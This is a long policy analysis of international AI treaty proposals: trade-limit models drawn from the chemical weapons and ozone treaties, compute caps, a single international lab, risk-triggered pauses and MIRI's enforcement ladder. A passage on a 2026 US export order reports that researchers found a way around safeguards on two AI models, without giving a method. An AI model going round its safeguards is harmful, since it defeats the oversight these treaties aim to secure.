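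When Schedule 3 chemicals are exported to a non-party, its government must certify the quantity, the final user and the purpose, and promise not to resell the chemicals, according to the treaty text at Acts Online. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention Requirements* (2001) makes the American exporter responsible for obtaining this certificate. A similar rule for AI chips would make the seller find out who would use the chips and for what.

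Inspectors give 48 hours' notice of a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant and 120 hours for a Schedule 3 plant. A party that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in that country, declared or not. The accused state cannot refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the visit. The state may cover equipment or shut down computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. This arrangement is called managed access, and AI companies would probably want it too.

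No party requested a challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years. A request openly accuses another country, and the accusing government may look foolish if inspectors find nothing. The United States also weakened the system by passing a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

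Even so, the trade limits seem to have helped persuade the United States to join. Before the Senate voted in April 1997, American chemical companies warned that they could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the convention 74 to 26, and the United States ratified it four days before it entered into force.

### Syria

Trade limits had much less effect on Syria. It stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention for 13 years after the ban on Schedule 2 trade began, and joined only in October 2013, when the United States was threatening military strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which international teams had removed by June 2014.

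Syria's declaration was incomplete, and the attacks continued. UN and OPCW investigators held the Syrian government responsible for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed a Security Council renewal of the investigators' mandate. The other parties to the convention suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was about the strongest measure they could take without the Council.

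Inspectors made real progress only after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. In August 2026 they verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, the OPCW's director-general told the parties (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). It was the first such work in Syria since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). In November the new government announced the destruction of a first chemical missile, the state news agency reported (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026). Syria had by then been a party for 13 years, and the change of government did more to expose its remaining weapons than any of the treaty's provisions.

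### Why trade limits can make joining self-reinforcing

A country benefits when others protect the ozone layer, whether or not it does so itself, so each country has a reason to leave the work to the rest. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models treaties that no outside authority can enforce and finds that they achieve little when many countries are involved.

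*Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (Ruhr University Bochum, 2021) uses a later version of his model to show why. Suppose that restraint costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. A group of three would not form, because each member would gain only 0.9 at a cost of 1. In a group of four, each member gains 1.2, and none wants to leave because the other three would then abandon restraint too. But in a group of five, a member that leaves saves 1 and loses only 0.3, since the other four would continue. The treaty therefore ends up with four members, however many countries there are.

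A ban on trade with outsiders changes this calculation. Say that an outsider saves a compliance cost *c* by staying out, but loses trade worth *t* with each of the *k* countries that have joined. It does better to join when

*tk* > *c*

With *c* = 10 and *t* = 2, a country gains by joining once there are more than five parties. If three countries have joined, an outsider loses 6 in trade and saves 10, so it stays out. If six have joined, it loses 12, so it joins too, which raises the loss for the next outsider to 14. Below the tipping point of five, members have a reason to leave, and each departure strengthens that reason for those that remain.

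This simple version leaves out the trade that a new party gives up with the countries still outside. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, include this cost by assuming that outsiders retaliate with tariffs of their own. In a world of *N* countries, a country then gains by joining only when

*k* > (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/2*t*

With 21 countries and the same costs as before, the tipping point rises from 5 to 12.5, so a country joins only once 13 others have joined. The tipping point is now always more than half of the other countries. If *c* is more than 40 in this example, there is no tipping point, because even losing trade with all 20 others would cost less than complying.

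A treaty can protect countries from the risk of joining too early by taking effect only after enough of them have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed 11 ratifications from countries that together accounted for at least two thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea in a game that students in Germany played for money in groups of five. In one version, any single player could force the whole group to link trade to cooperation. In another, the link took effect only if the number of players who voted for it passed the tipping point, and those who had voted for it then had to cooperate.

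When the gains from trade were low, all 20 groups tried the link under the first rule, but fewer than half cooperated successfully. Under the second rule, three quarters of the groups tried it and succeeded. When the gains were high, 15 of the 19 groups that tried it under the first rule did very well, as did almost all of the 19 that tried it under the second. The result favours a minimum number of ratifications, especially where the trade at stake is modest, although five students are a poor model of nearly 200 governments.

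Barrett and Dannenberg cite a 2015 study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early ratifications of the Montreal Protocol led other countries to ratify. Barrett argues that the parties never had to carry out their threat to restrict trade because outsiders believed it. The threat was credible because a ban would have benefited the parties by keeping production from moving to non-parties.

### When the argument weakens

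The formula gives every trading partner equal weight, but trade is uneven. If an outsider trades mainly with other outsiders, each party might account for only 0.5 of its trade instead of 2. The outsider would then lose 6 from a ban by 12 parties, which is less than the 10 it saves. A large treaty can therefore fail to persuade countries to join if they trade mostly with one another.

A substitute supplier has the same effect. If a country can replace three quarters of its lost trade elsewhere, *t* again falls from 2 to 0.5, and the tipping point rises from 5 parties to 20. The supplier also profits from the ban by gaining customers the parties have turned away.

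The hardest country to bring in is one that gains a strategic advantage from staying out. Egypt and North Korea have never signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and Israel has signed but not ratified it, although the trade limits apply to all three. With AI, the advantage might grow as more countries join, because each country that holds back leaves the outsider with one fewer competitor. If every new party adds *g* to the outsider's advantage, the outsider joins only when (*t* − *g*)*k* exceeds *c*. With *g* = 1, the tipping point doubles to 10 parties. If *g* reaches 2, no number of parties is enough, and the process that made the Montreal Protocol universal does not start.

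A harsher penalty would raise *t*, but Barrett warns that threats usually become less believable as they become more severe. Non-members may also see a severe penalty as illegitimate and respond with a trade war. He adds that a treaty must punish members that break the rules as well as non-members, or a country could escape the penalty by joining and then cheating. Governments that expect to face such penalties may push for weaker rules.

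### What countries could withhold over AI

Advanced chips are the obvious counterpart to CFCs. Parties to an AI treaty could sell them only to one another, as parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention do with Schedule 2 chemicals. But chips last for years, so a country that expected a ban could stockpile them, and China is building its own supply. The threat of a ban also works only if a country can get the chips by joining. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so China has less to lose from a ban than a country that can buy them freely. The United States would have to offer China access in return for joining, which would mean selling to its main rival.

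Access to cloud computing, the rental of chips over the internet, is easier to withdraw because the customer has nothing to stockpile. A provider can close an account in a day if it knows the customer's true identity. Parties could also bar non-members' AI services from their markets. That would hurt a developer that depends on foreign sales, but it would do less harm to one with a home market as large as America's or China's.

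Parties to the Montreal Protocol could ban imports of refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members, but they dropped a plan to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them, because experts judged it unworkable. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise block a foreign chatbot, but they would struggle to identify a drug or a piece of software that an outsider had designed with a banned model.

These measures are better suited to bringing in third countries than to winning over the two countries that matter most, the United States and China. Finke considers an agreement that covers the NATO countries and China but leaves some weaker states outside. Nearly all suppliers of advanced chips would then be members or their close allies, so an outsider would have few other places to buy them. Between the United States and China alone, each would face only one potential party, so *k* could be at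 most one. The measures would induce either country to join only if it would lose more from the other's refusal to trade than the entire cost of compliance.

The costs were also much lower for ozone. Barrett points out that substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and that the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make and sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits outweighed the costs for most countries, and that some influential countries had reason to act alone. Because *c* in the formula was small, a modest trade threat was enough.

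Frontier developers have no such replacement product. Under a compute cap they could still sell and improve today's models, but a government that expects large economic or military gains from more powerful AI will not consider this an equal substitute. If equally capable AI could be built safely at little extra cost, developers could sell the safer product, as the chemical companies did, and the two cases would be much more similar.

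Governments also had more time to deal with ozone depletion. They agreed on a framework without binding limits in 1985, added modest cuts two years later and spent decades tightening them. Finke thinks AI is moving too fast for this approach. He would set the limits at the start and let the parties decide later when to relax them.

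## Draft treaties that cap training or pause it when risk is judged too high

In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil of the campaign group ControlAI, who were among the first people to draft an AI treaty, rejected the gradual approach that had worked for ozone. They wrote a full treaty text whose second article limited training, and timed it for the first AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park that November. A related proposal from the same autumn would have moved the most advanced work into one international facility. In 2025 the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, proposed letting companies continue training until official testers judged the risk unacceptable.

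### The compute-cap treaty of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the full draft treaty. Each party would ban its companies and armed forces from developing, transferring, possessing or using AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand H100 chips could perform that much computation in about three days. Developers could build systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP if they showed that they were following suitable safety rules, such as those on information security and outside audits.

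Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the draft's cap. Because the draft also bans possessing and using models over the cap, OpenAI would apparently have had to withdraw GPT-4.

Another clause bans human-level AI and superintelligence however little compute they need. It resembles the general ban in the Chemical Weapons Convention. But the draft defines human-level AI as AI that performs as well as people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", and it assigns nobody to decide when a model meets this definition. Today's best models arguably already do.

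Under the draft, parties promise to negotiate later, in good faith, to create an agency that would administer the cap, check compliance, adjust the thresholds and study how to control powerful AI. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until it existed, governments would report their own large concentrations of chips and meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap. They would also have to test their ability to stop a training run or withdraw a model. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) suggests drills in which a government has OpenAI switch off ChatGPT for a few minutes.

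The draft contains no penalties. A government that suspects someone of building banned AI reports it to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. Miotti and Wasil propose sanctions and export controls on advanced chips for countries that do not join, but the treaty text includes neither.

The treaty would enter into force 60 days after any two countries had ratified it. Two small states could therefore bind themselves while American and Chinese companies carried on as before. Requiring more ratifications guards against this. A party could leave on six months' notice, twice the period in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

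Miotti and Wasil hoped that one leading country would first impose a cap at home, that a second summit would consider the treaty six months after the Bletchley Park summit, and that most of the major AI powers would sign it by November 2024. No government imposed the cap. The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced voluntary pledges from companies instead.

### One facility for the most advanced work

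The agency Miotti and Wasil had in mind was the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) that the consortium be the only institution in the world allowed to train models above the cap, which they also set at 10²⁴ FLOP.

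Hausenloy and colleagues argue for a single facility partly because a model might become dangerous during training. An audit of the finished product could then come too late. They want supervisors who watch training throughout and can abort it, which is easier in one building than in a dozen competing companies.

Competition is another reason. Safer designs may cost more or do less, and a company that adopts them can lose customers to one that does not. MAGIC would have no rivals, so its researchers could begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, try to prove them safe, and stop if they could not.

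Concentrating the work would also make it easier to guard. The facility would run on specialised hardware cut off from the internet, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate compartments and could go to prison for leaking secrets.

A monopoly would also simplify inspection elsewhere, as Baruch argued in 1946. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, a study from the University of Oxford, accepts that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring than rules that let each country run its own projects, but warns that a monopoly could erode national sovereignty. The study also finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. This is a serious problem for MAGIC and for any other limit that governments expect to take away a military advantage.

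Countries that joined MAGIC would share its results, beginning with scientific discoveries such as new medical treatments. They would order cloud providers to block training runs above the cap and deny outsiders advanced chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their proposal. Safety research might advance faster in many laboratories with different ideas, so they would accept a network of fewer than ten, though this would be less secure. A method for getting more capability out of a small model could be dangerous if it leaked, because someone could apply it to a large one. They find the Manhattan Project reassuring because it kept its purpose secret from 1942 while employing some 130,000 people at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and a spy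 at MAGIC might be able to copy the finished model itself.

The proposals do not address whether governments would agree to them. In the scenario they describe, the United States and a few other countries would first impose national bans, which a treaty could later join together.

### A pause that depends on a finding of risk

Scholefield and colleagues reject the monopoly, and their Conditional AI Safety Treaty makes no exception for an international laboratory. It relies instead on AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models in countries such as Britain, Japan and Canada.

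Under this treaty, cloud providers would report how much compute their customers use, so that governments could find large training runs. Once a developer's model passed a compute threshold, the institutes would test it at intervals during training. They would have more access than an ordinary user, in some cases to the numbers inside the model. Accredited private auditors would examine the company's security and how it handles risk. If the institutes decided that the model posed an unacceptable risk, because people might lose control of it or misuse it, the parties would have to make the developer pause. The same rules would ideally apply to military models. The treaty would be effective only if both the United States and China joined.

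This design draws on a review of earlier proposals, in which Scholefield and colleagues found that some have several levels of threshold. Tolga Bilge, for example, would ban training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even in the joint international laboratory he proposes. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define their upper levels by "tolerable" and "unacceptable" risk and give no figure for compute.

The proposals for institutions differ more. PauseAI wants a new international safety agency. Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries rather than companies. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Other researchers expect no treaty soon and would rather strengthen existing bodies and non-binding standards.

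The review has much more on how to detect a breach than on how to punish one. The main sanctions it describes are refusing cloud services to unlicensed developers and restricting trade. Scholefield and colleagues leave enforcement to each state in their own treaty, although they cite research by Steven Hoffman and others which found that treaties worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and contained enforcement mechanisms.

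The proposal also leaves some central terms open. The institutes would choose the compute threshold, and the proposal does not define unacceptable risk or set a condition for ending a pause. It is also inconsistent about the burden of proof. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the pause follows if they "determine" that it does. If the tests are inconclusive, the developer would have to stop under the first wording but could continue under the second.

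The scope of the pause is also uncertain. In the recommendations, it applies to the model the institutes have judged, but Otto (2025), in *New AI safety treaty paper out!*, describes the aim more broadly, as pausing AI once its risks become unacceptable. The difference matters if several companies are training similar models and the institutes have finished testing only one of them.

### Who would judge the risk

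For security reasons, an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country. The institutes would therefore have to accept one another's results, with American and Chinese testers each judging their own country's models. According to Scholefield and colleagues, China had no official institute in early 2025, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

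The proposal has no voting rule for the network, and every obvious choice has a drawback. If only the home institute could order a pause, its government might press it to spare a leading domestic company. If any institute could order one, a government could use a finding of risk to hold back a rival. If all of them had to agree, each would have a veto.

The evidence could also be disputed. A small change in a test's wording can alter a model's score, and testers cannot foresee every dangerous ability. Luca Righetti, a researcher whom Scholefield and colleagues discuss, points out that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge probably cannot help a novice make a weapon, but one that passes may not be able to either, because answering questions is easier than guiding laboratory work. He recommends tests that would settle the matter for policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether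 non-experts could make a bioweapon. Such a trial could easily last longer than the training run and finish too late to stop it.

Miotti and Wasil would make developers prove that their models are safe, as nuclear regulators do with companies that build reactors. In the United States, such a company must show that its reactor would raise the cancer risk of people living nearby by less than 0.1 percent. But Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to show that an advanced model is safe, so a strict version of their rule would amount to a ban for now.

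An American case from June 2026 gives some idea of how a risk-based halt can go. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) recounts that Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told the treasury secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign person without a licence. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone.

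Anthropic said the department's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It is still unclear whether anyone independent had checked Amazon's findings. Fortune (2026) reported that, after two weeks of talks, the department let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order.

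The government acted quickly, which is encouraging for a treaty that relies on states to enforce a pause. But few people outside the government could tell whether the order was justified. Rasser notes that the Pentagon had been in a public dispute with Anthropic since March, so some observers would suspect retaliation. China would have even more reason to doubt an American finding against a Chinese model.

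Rasser wants Congress to create a security review agency with limited emergency powers and protection from political and industry pressure. Allied countries could eventually recognise its findings. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have the government go to court to halt a system's development or use, so that a judge could hear both sides. A treaty would need an equivalent court or agency that both the US and China trusted, and none exists.

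Testing has also become less open since Scholefield and colleagues wrote. They were encouraged that the British and American institutes jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In September 2026, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the British institute was reportedly not going to get access to the two companies' new models. A treaty could make access compulsory, but it could no longer simply build on what the companies already do voluntarily.

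In June, the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it by September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In November it refused to release key documents about the framework, despite an earlier agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Other governments are unlikely to accept American findings if they cannot see the tests behind them.

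### A cap compared with a trigger

A cap on training is easier to check than a pause triggered by a judgement of risk, because it depends on a quantity that inspectors can measure. If two governments disagree over whether a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP, they are disagreeing about a fact. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), inspectors could examine chips' operating speed, memory and connections. How they would do this inside a data centre is a separate problem.

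The main weakness of a cap is that it ages. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. After *t* years, a company that stays under a fixed cap *C* can train a model that would originally have needed

*C* × 3*ᵗ*

By 2026, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP set in 2023 would allow training equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023, more than the estimated training compute for GPT-4. To keep the cap as strict as it was in 2023, the parties would have had to lower it to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP by 2026. Reaching the original cap in a month takes a thousand H100s, but reaching the lower one would take only 37, so inspectors would have many more places to watch.

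The 2023 draft provides for this with an annual meeting, held mainly to lower the cap. However, the draft does not specify how the parties would vote, and a country whose companies were close to the limit would have a strong reason to object. Each reduction could also outlaw models that were legal the year before, because the ban covers possession and use.

Even a training cap that the parties kept up to date would miss some of the risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the abilities of powerful systems increasingly depend on the software around a model, which a company could improve without a new training run.

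A trigger can account for these changes because testers look at what a system can do, however the developer built it. It should also be easier to accept at first, since a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated can sign expecting that the pause will never come. Many companies have already accepted the principle for themselves. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features of their safety policies, although each company decides for itself whether those conditions apply.

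If a treaty pauses training only when risk is judged too high, the parties would have to settle their disagreement about the danger when a valuable model is nearly finished and its developer has the most to lose. Under a cap, they would have that argument before anyone starts training.

All these designs combine compute thresholds with risk assessment to some extent. Scholefield and colleagues use a compute threshold to decide which models to test, while the 2023 draft requires evidence of safety below its cap. The designs differ most when nobody can show whether a very large model is safe. The 2023 draft forbids such a model, while the conditional treaty may allow it, depending on which of its two wordings applies. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt work towards superintelligence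 altogether, but they accept that new development methods could weaken even that agreement.

The leading countries probably would not accept any of these limits today. A reader of Otto's announcement objected that dominant countries resist giving up an advantage, as large polluters have done in climate talks. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues also expect that people may respond only after AI has done concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents now. A trigger might then gain support quickly, but too late to prevent the harm that prompted that support.

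### Whether the details must come first

The 2023 draft has fourteen articles, so another common objection, that nobody can say what an AI treaty would contain, is not literally true. But the draft leaves the agency to later talks and has no penalties, and the conditional treaty does not define unacceptable risk, so critics can fairly say that the difficult parts are missing.

Supporters answer that governments usually agree on a goal first and work out the text while they bargain. Countries begin trade talks, for instance, without knowing what the other side will refuse to give up. On this view, a shared purpose matters most, and the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement shows what happens without one. WHO members decided in 2021 to negotiate a treaty after failures in the response to COVID-19. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others cared more about supply chains, stronger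 health systems or diseases that spread from animals. The agreement they adopted in May 2025 addresses each of these aims but leaves every government in control of its own health policy. The United States had left the talks that January, and members left the rules for sharing dangerous pathogens and the resulting vaccines to a later annex.

Supporters compare an AI treaty to the treaties on nuclear weapons. Governments agreed on the goal of avoiding nuclear war, and over several decades they negotiated separate treaties on testing, the spread of weapons and the size of arsenals. Supporters say an AI treaty would have a similarly clear purpose, to stop anyone building superintelligence until it is safe.

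The pandemic agreement shows that years of drafting cannot make up for the lack of a shared goal, but a shared goal is not enough either. In 1946 the American and Soviet governments both said they wanted to abolish atomic weapons, and the talks still failed. It is also far from certain that the American and Chinese governments share the goal that treaty supporters attribute to them.

Under a framework convention, states would first agree on general duties and add specific ones later in protocols, as they did for ozone. Villalobos and Maas (2024) explore this route for AI in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They suggest listing the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating each one, to keep the initial agreement from being too vague. This would reduce the delay that worries Finke, though states can miss a deadline.

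Some details may never need to be in the treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* treats many of its numbers as guesses that governments could settle elsewhere. The NPT set a precedent by leaving the specifics of inspection to agreements between each country and the IAEA. A treaty could similarly leave the number for a compute cap to a technical body. Deciding what counts as an unacceptable risk is harder to delegate, because it is partly a political choice about how much danger to tolerate and for what benefit.

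In a more recent proposal, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit both the development and the deployment of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. A compute cap is easier to verify and audit than a finding of unacceptable risk. A risk-based trigger for a pause could be easier to check if the institutes shared their tests and results, so that auditors in other countries could repeat the work before a government had to order one.

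## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The 2023 draft left most inspection to later talks and had no penalties. In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a draft that covers both inspection and penalties. Two months earlier, MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, had argued in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Scher and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team wrote the draft's fifteen articles to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades. They think even a 10 percent chance of extinction would justify a halt.

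When Scher and colleagues published the draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, they still said that governments lacked the political will to adopt it, and offered it as a goal to work towards.

### Two governments in charge

The states that join would form a coalition under an Executive Council. The council would begin with two members, the United States and China, and could act only if both agreed. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, approve training runs and propose changes to the rules, but either government could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the body's director-general could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

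An earlier version, from *If Anyone Builds It*, spread power more widely. It gave most decisions to a council of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could order an inspection. The November draft should appeal more to the United States and China, since nobody could outvote them, but other members would have much less say. The two governments could amend the agreement without the others' consent, so France or India, for example, would have to accept each amendment or leave.

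Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan promise to follow the agreement's rules and admit inspectors without formally joining, as it already does for nuclear material.

### What developers could still train

The draft bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same cap as in 2023. DeepSeek used about three times as much compute to train V3, released in December 2024. Scher and colleagues set the cap low to leave a margin for unexpected abilities and better algorithms.

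Developers could train models with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. They would first have to submit their code and an estimate of the compute, and let inspectors see the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without permission.

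The agreement would let people keep using existing models that exceed the cap, a use the 2023 draft would have outlawed. Between 50 and 100 such models existed in mid-2025, and anyone can download many of them, so banning their use would be impractical. But nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology, unless either government objected.

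The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that ability, so the draft treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it intended.

### Why the size of a chip cluster matters

A cap on training works only if inspectors can find the chips that someone might use to exceed it. The length of a run depends on how many chips work on it:

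time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. The last column shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably easy |
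| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Difficult |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could break the draft's cap in a month, and inspectors might miss it. Sixteen chips would take about five years, which is too slow to be very useful. The draft therefore requires states to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

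Scher and colleagues' own estimates allow a smaller margin for error. They assume that developers use 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise, and run the chips at half their peak speed. On those assumptions, 16 chips would reach the cap in two years and 1,000 chips in under 12 days.

A cheat could also divide the work among many small clusters. Sixty-three clusters of 16 chips would together cost about $31 million and have the power of roughly 1,000 chips. Using them together would violate the agreement, but each would look legal on its own. To make this harder, the draft also limits the memory of an undeclared cluster and counts chips with fast connections between them as one cluster.

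Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. If only 1,000 of those chips, 1 percent of the lower figure, stayed hidden, whoever held them could complete a banned training run in a month.

### Gathering the chips

Each party would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to register its clusters and put them in declared facilities. Large data centres could stay where they were under their existing owners, but inspectors would monitor them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely. Any later move would need 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

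The draft's timetable for monitoring chip clusters is inconsistent. An appendix would have authorities monitor clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. It allows two years for the smallest clusters, but the agreement itself gives 120 days for all of them. A country that followed the appendix could be in breach of the agreement for most of those two years.

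New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them. The technical body would follow each chip from the factory to a declared site, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop production. The council could also limit total production so that no country built up enough spare chips to leave the agreement and race ahead. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was being used for, the owner would have to switch them off.

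### Limits on research

Better algorithms would gradually make small clusters dangerous too. If algorithms improved threefold each year, then after three years 16 chips could do in about 67 days what once took them five years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of yearly improvement ranging from threefold to sixtyfold. At the highest rate, 16 chips could do the same work in a month after one year.

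In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory define a policy's "enforcement breaking point" as the point at which the compute needed for a violation falls so low that the policy stops working. At a threefold yearly improvement, the 16-chip limit would probably reach this point in about three years.

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites and on designing better AI chips. The technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research, but work on specific uses such as drug discovery could continue.

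Controlling chips would not be enough to enforce these rules. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Inspectors would also have to watch people, and the paper lists 28 possible measures, from rewards for whistleblowers to automated review of companies' code. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff.

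Each government would set its own penalties, which Scher thinks could include prison. He guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, a tenfold saving in compute would take at least 21 years instead of about two, and the 16-chip limit would stay effective much longer. But Scher calls his estimate speculative, and a single discovery can match years of ordinary progress. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

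### Countries that stay outside

Scher and colleagues think an American pause might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China both paused but did nothing about the rest of the world, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

The draft restricts trade with non-parties more than the Montreal Protocol does. Members would normally refuse to sell non-parties AI chips or the machines that make those chips. Members would also need permission to sell them any chip made with 28-nanometre or more advanced technology, which includes the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. Few countries could do without that trade. But a ban on phone chips would also hurt the members' own exporters, and Barrett's warning that severe threats are less believable applies here.

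Non-members could at first rent monitored chips in member countries. In a reply to critics, MIRI adds that members should get access to shared computing clusters, and that richer members should help poorer ones pay for monitoring. MIRI would bar non-members' AI services from members' markets so that companies could not gain customers by avoiding the rules.

MIRI admits that countries outside the agreement could still undermine it. A few leading researchers might move there, for example, and continue work that is banned at home. The draft agreement would make such work a crime for citizens of member countries anywhere in the world. MIRI also accepts that better algorithms developed outside the coalition could eventually cancel out its advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

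### The enforcement ladder

Enforcement would begin with a question to the suspected state and could end with an attack on its data centres.

| Step | What could happen | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The accused party replies within 36 hours and explains itself within five days | Any party |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors enter a suspected site within 24 hours | The United States and China together |
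| Finding of a violation | Extra monitoring, surrender of chips or a call for sanctions | The United States and China together |
| Outside pressure | Trade sanctions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council | Each state, or the Security Council for UN measures |
| "Protective Actions" | Cyberattacks, seizure of chips or military strikes | Any party with "credible evidence"; the council reviews the action |

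The United States or China could veto an inspection, whereas stopping one under the Chemical Weapons Convention requires a three-quarters vote. But a party could use force alone, without the council's approval, and in an emergency could do so without first trying milder measures.

Under the draft, an attack must be necessary, proportionate and aimed only at stopping superintelligence, and the attacker must publicly explain what would end the attack. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

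Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But Article 51 refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs", and many governments reject its use against a threat that is still developing. A country that never joined the agreement would not have consented to these terms.

The draft cites the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. But inspectors lost track of the country's uranium after the attack, and a copy of an AI model would be even harder to trace.

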